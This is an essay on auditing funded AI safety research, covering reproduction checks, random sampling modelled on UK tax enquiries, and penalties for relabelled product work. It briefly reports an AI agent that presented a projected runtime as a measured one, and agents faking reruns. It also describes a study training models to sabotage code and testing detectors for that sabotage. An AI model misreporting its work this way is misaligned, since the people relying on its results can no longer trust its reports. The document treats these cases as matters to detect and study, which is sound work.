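STOC now allows each author at most five submissions. All authors must be human and named, the papers are public, and everyone may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the hardest steps. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference. A safety funder that wants newcomers should not copy the one-paper limit.

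Limits like these protect reviewers, but they don't make the number of papers a good measure of research. Sixty teams, each writing its papers jointly, could still send 300 papers to STOC alone. Instead of counting papers, the auditors of a safety scheme should read two outputs from each project they examine: one that the team considers its best, and one that the auditors draw at random from the yearly list that the grant agreement requires. The team's choice helps to show what the grant achieved, and the random one helps to show whether the rest of the list is padding.

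### The steps of an output audit

One example is the university group that trains models to sabotage code and compares three ways of catching them. It reports that its best detector catches 85% of the sabotage.

The auditors start by rerunning the code. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning results, defines a result as *reproducible* if an independent team can obtain it from the original code and data. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 papers that ICML, another leading conference, had selected as spotlights in 2026. Five people independently reran 1,463 results, and 70.3% matched. Another 12.5% ran but gave different numbers, and 12.7% were blocked by missing files, software conflicts or faulty code. The remaining 4.4% needed too much computing or restricted access.

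That is close to a best case, since the researchers considered only papers with public code and then dropped 14 of the 50 they had sampled, mostly because files were missing or the experiments were too expensive.

Their test for a match is one that a funder can copy. The published value must lie within:

**m ± 3.04 × s**

Here m is the mean of the five reruns and s is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Suppose five reruns of the sabotage detector catch 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%. Then m is 80, s is about 1.6, and the range runs from 75.2% to 84.8%, so the reported 85% falls just outside it. Unstable results match more easily under this rule, because more variation widens the range. In nearly a third of the matching results, the gap between the highest and lowest rerun was more than 10% of the published value. Auditors should therefore report how much the reruns varied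 as well as whether the result matched.

**Testing on new data and models** is necessary because a rerun repeats the team's mistakes. A common one is *data leakage*, where information from the test slips into the training data and inflates the score. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites a count of 648 papers with this error in fields that use machine learning. The auditors should run the detector on code the team has never seen, and then on a model the team has never used. If the detector fails on the new code, the team probably tuned it to its own examples. If it fails only on the new model, the method applies more narrowly, which is a fault only if the team claimed it would work more widely.

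Another expert or a proof-checking program can check a mathematical proof. Where people judged the results, as in many experiments on AI debate, auditors need the judges' instructions and ratings. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information, so the grant agreement should require teams to keep these records.

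A relabelled product feature may pass both tests, because it can work as reported. Auditors have the best chance of finding it by **comparing the results with the proposal and the team's earlier work**. Reviewers can remove the safety wording from the finished work and repeat the pre-award screen. They can also check the dates on code and data files, and ask a company how much of the project's code is now in its product. A high share doesn't prove relabelling, but it can help auditors decide where to look.

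Finally, the auditors **interview the people who did the work**, for about 45 minutes each. They ask which experiments failed, why the team chose its comparisons, and what would happen if one setting changed. Anyone whose salary the grant paid for a year should be able to answer. A live conversation is a better test than STOC's recorded video, because an author can read an AI-written script on video. STOC lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but a funder should treat a poor interview only as a reason to ask for more evidence, since some good researchers explain themselves badly under pressure or in a second language.

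### Letting AI agents do the checking

Wang and colleagues also asked AI agents to use the original code to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had reproduced. Four agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 5, reached 89.2%. The average rose to 92.6% when another agent had first repaired the code, fixed the software set-up, and written launch scripts and a guide. Preparing each paper this way cost about $140 in model fees, and rerunning it with Opus 5 cost about $80. At those prices, the example scheme could rerun work from all 60 projects for roughly $13,000, plus the cost of computing.

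A harder test gave much lower rates. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models. Without the trained models the best rate was 27%, and without code it was 15%. Nobody had first confirmed that the results were reproducible, and the researchers did not test the strongest models available.

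The agents often gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing they were allowed. A human researcher who deliberately ignored the authors' code, Edward Raff, reproduced 162 of 255 papers in an earlier study, though he chose different papers and had a different standard of success. **When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the funder has learned only that a person should look at it.**

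Agents can also produce the right number without doing the experiment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that measured 32.5 seconds and reported a projected 206 seconds as if it had timed the full run. They therefore used a second AI system to trace each result back to the run that produced it. Two people checked 818 of the results and found 39 invalid. OpenAI's Codex had caught 31 of these and Anthropic's Claude 24, and each had wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid ones.

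These AI auditors were looking for faked reruns. Neither study tested whether AI can tell safety research from product work described in safety terms. The example scheme should use agents to rerun work from every project and leave the comparisons, interviews and final judgements to people. It can make these reruns easier by requiring every team to hand over working code, a software set-up, launch scripts and a guide.

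### Random checks on UK research tax relief

People cannot audit every project this thoroughly, so the funder has to choose which ones to examine closely. The best model is the UK tax authority, HMRC, which runs a tax relief for company research. HMRC assesses the risk of every claim but can examine only a few in detail. Checking the most suspicious claims recovers a lot of money per check, but it doesn't show how many errors the other claims contain. HMRC therefore began drawing a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized firms and examining every claim in it.

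HMRC had estimated that error and fraud took 5.5% of the money in the scheme for smaller firms, but the first results from the random enquiries put the figure at 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimated loss for 2020–21, including the scheme mainly for larger firms, rose from £338 million to £1.13 billion. The new rate is close to the 24.2% that Chen and colleagues found in China, but HMRC's figure also includes honest mistakes, such as miscalculated claims and misunderstood rules, as Tax Adviser points out.

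HMRC then checked far more claims, including 20% of them before payment (BDO's *R&D tax enquiries*). The estimated loss across both schemes fell from 13.3% in 2022–23 to 5.9%, or £481 million, in 2024–25, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. The checks probably caused some of the fall, but the government also changed the relief's rules in those years. Enquiries take a long time, so estimates for recent years are less certain.

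Random enquiries also burden honest firms. *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, an adviser's article in Taxation, complains that they catch genuine claims. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) urged HMRC not to harm such claims when tackling abuse. Random checks will always catch them, because most of the people selected have done nothing wrong. Claims from smaller firms fell by about 23% in one year, according to HMRC, but the total doesn't show how many of the missing claims were honest. HMRC also left large companies out of the sample, so the whole burden fell on small firms.

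A grant funder can be fairer by including large companies in its audits and paying every audited team for its time. Five days at £400 a day would cost £2,000 per audit. The funder can also ask why errors happened, as HMRC did when it sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies (ICAEW, *HMRC to contact R&D tax relief claimants following compliance checks*, 2023). If several teams misread the same sentence in the call, the funder should rewrite that sentence.

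### How many projects to audit

If 6 of the example scheme's 60 projects are relabelled and the funder audits 12 at random, the audit has about a 75% chance of including at least one relabelled project. The chance that all six are among the 48 unaudited projects is 48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 × 45/57 × 44/56 × 43/55, or about 25%.

Auditors may examine a relabelled project without recognising it. If they recognise 60% of the relabelled projects they examine, the chance that they catch at least one falls to about 54%. The chance that any given relabelled project is caught, q, is then 12/60 × 0.6, or 0.12.

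Twelve audits also give only a very rough estimate of how common relabelling is. If they find one case, the true number among the 60 projects could be anything from 1 to 21. HMRC can sample from tens of thousands of claims, but a grant funder would again need to pool rounds or schemes to get a large enough sample.

The table assumes 40 hours of expert time per audit. Its last column shows how much a caught team must lose, on top of repaying the grant, before relabelling stops being worthwhile.

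| Projects audited | Chance of drawing at least one of six relabelled | Chance of catching a given one (q) | Expert hours | Further loss needed, as a multiple of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48% | 0.06 | 240 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.12 | 480 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 92% | 0.20 | 800 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.30 | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.60 | 2,400 | 0.7 |

At £75 an hour for experts, plus £2,000 per audit for the team's time, 12 audits cost £60,000. Auditing all 60 would cost £300,000, less than one average award. Expert time is again the scarce resource, since 60 audits would take 2,400 hours, three-quarters of what it took to choose the winners.

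### What would deter a relabeller

If the only penalty is repayment, a company that relabels a £500,000 project keeps the money 88% of the time and otherwise ends up where it started. On average it gains £440,000. To remove that gain, the further loss F on a grant of size G must be at least:

**F = G × (1 − q) / q**

With q at 0.12, F is about £3.7 million, more than seven times the grant. This assumes the whole grant is profit. If the company has to spend half the grant on safety work it didn't want to do, F falls to about £1.6 million.

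A funder is unlikely to collect such a sum. English courts can refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Even under the US False Claims Act, someone who knowingly defrauds the government can owe three times its loss plus fines, which adds only about two grants to the repayment. That is enough only when q is at least one third, and the example scheme would have to audit 34 projects to reach that level.

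**Bans on future funding** are easier to impose but weaker than they look. An ordinary applicant has a 7.5% chance of winning £500,000, so exclusion from the example scheme costs it £37,500 a round on average. That loss would take nearly 100 rounds to reach £3.7 million. A ban shared by all public research funders would deter a university, which depends on them, but it would also punish hundreds of colleagues who had no part in the project. The ban should therefore apply to the people responsible and continue if they change employer. It will have the least effect on a company that wants only one grant. Publishing the finding may worry that company more, if its customers buy from it because they trust it.

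It is better to raise q where the temptation is greatest. If 15 of the 60 awards go to companies, the funder could audit all 15 and a random 9 of the other 45, which would take 960 hours. This raises q to 0.6 for companies, cutting the further loss needed to two-thirds of the grant, and leaves q at 0.12 for everyone else. The funder should tell companies this before they apply.

### Keeping honest failure safe

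Heavy penalties are dangerous because auditors make mistakes. A random sample of 12 would contain about 11 honest projects and one relabelled one. If the auditors catch 60% of the relabelled projects and wrongly condemn 5% of the honest ones, about 43% of the teams they punish over many rounds will be innocent. If they wrongly condemn only 0.5%, about 7% of the punished teams will be innocent. AI auditors wrongly flagged 0.5% of reruns, but judging whether a project is about safety is harder.

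Fear of an audit, like fear of losing the last payment, can push researchers towards experiments that are likely to succeed, so the funder should decide in advance which audit findings carry a penalty. There should be no penalty for a negative result, or for code that no longer runs because a company has retired the model it used. If an analysis is unsound, the team should publish a correction, and the reviewers of its next proposal should see it. The funder should demand repayment and ban the team only when there is evidence that the team misled the funder, such as invented data, hidden earlier results, or an internal plan that describes the "safety project" as next year's product.

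Wang and colleagues used a safeguard that would work just as well with people. After one AI agent flagged a run for cheating, another tried to refute the charge, and the researchers did not count charges that remained uncertain. The example scheme could assign one reviewer to defend the team and let the team reply before anyone decides. Teams that report an overlap with their commercial work before the sample is drawn could also be allowed to return that part of the money without being banned.
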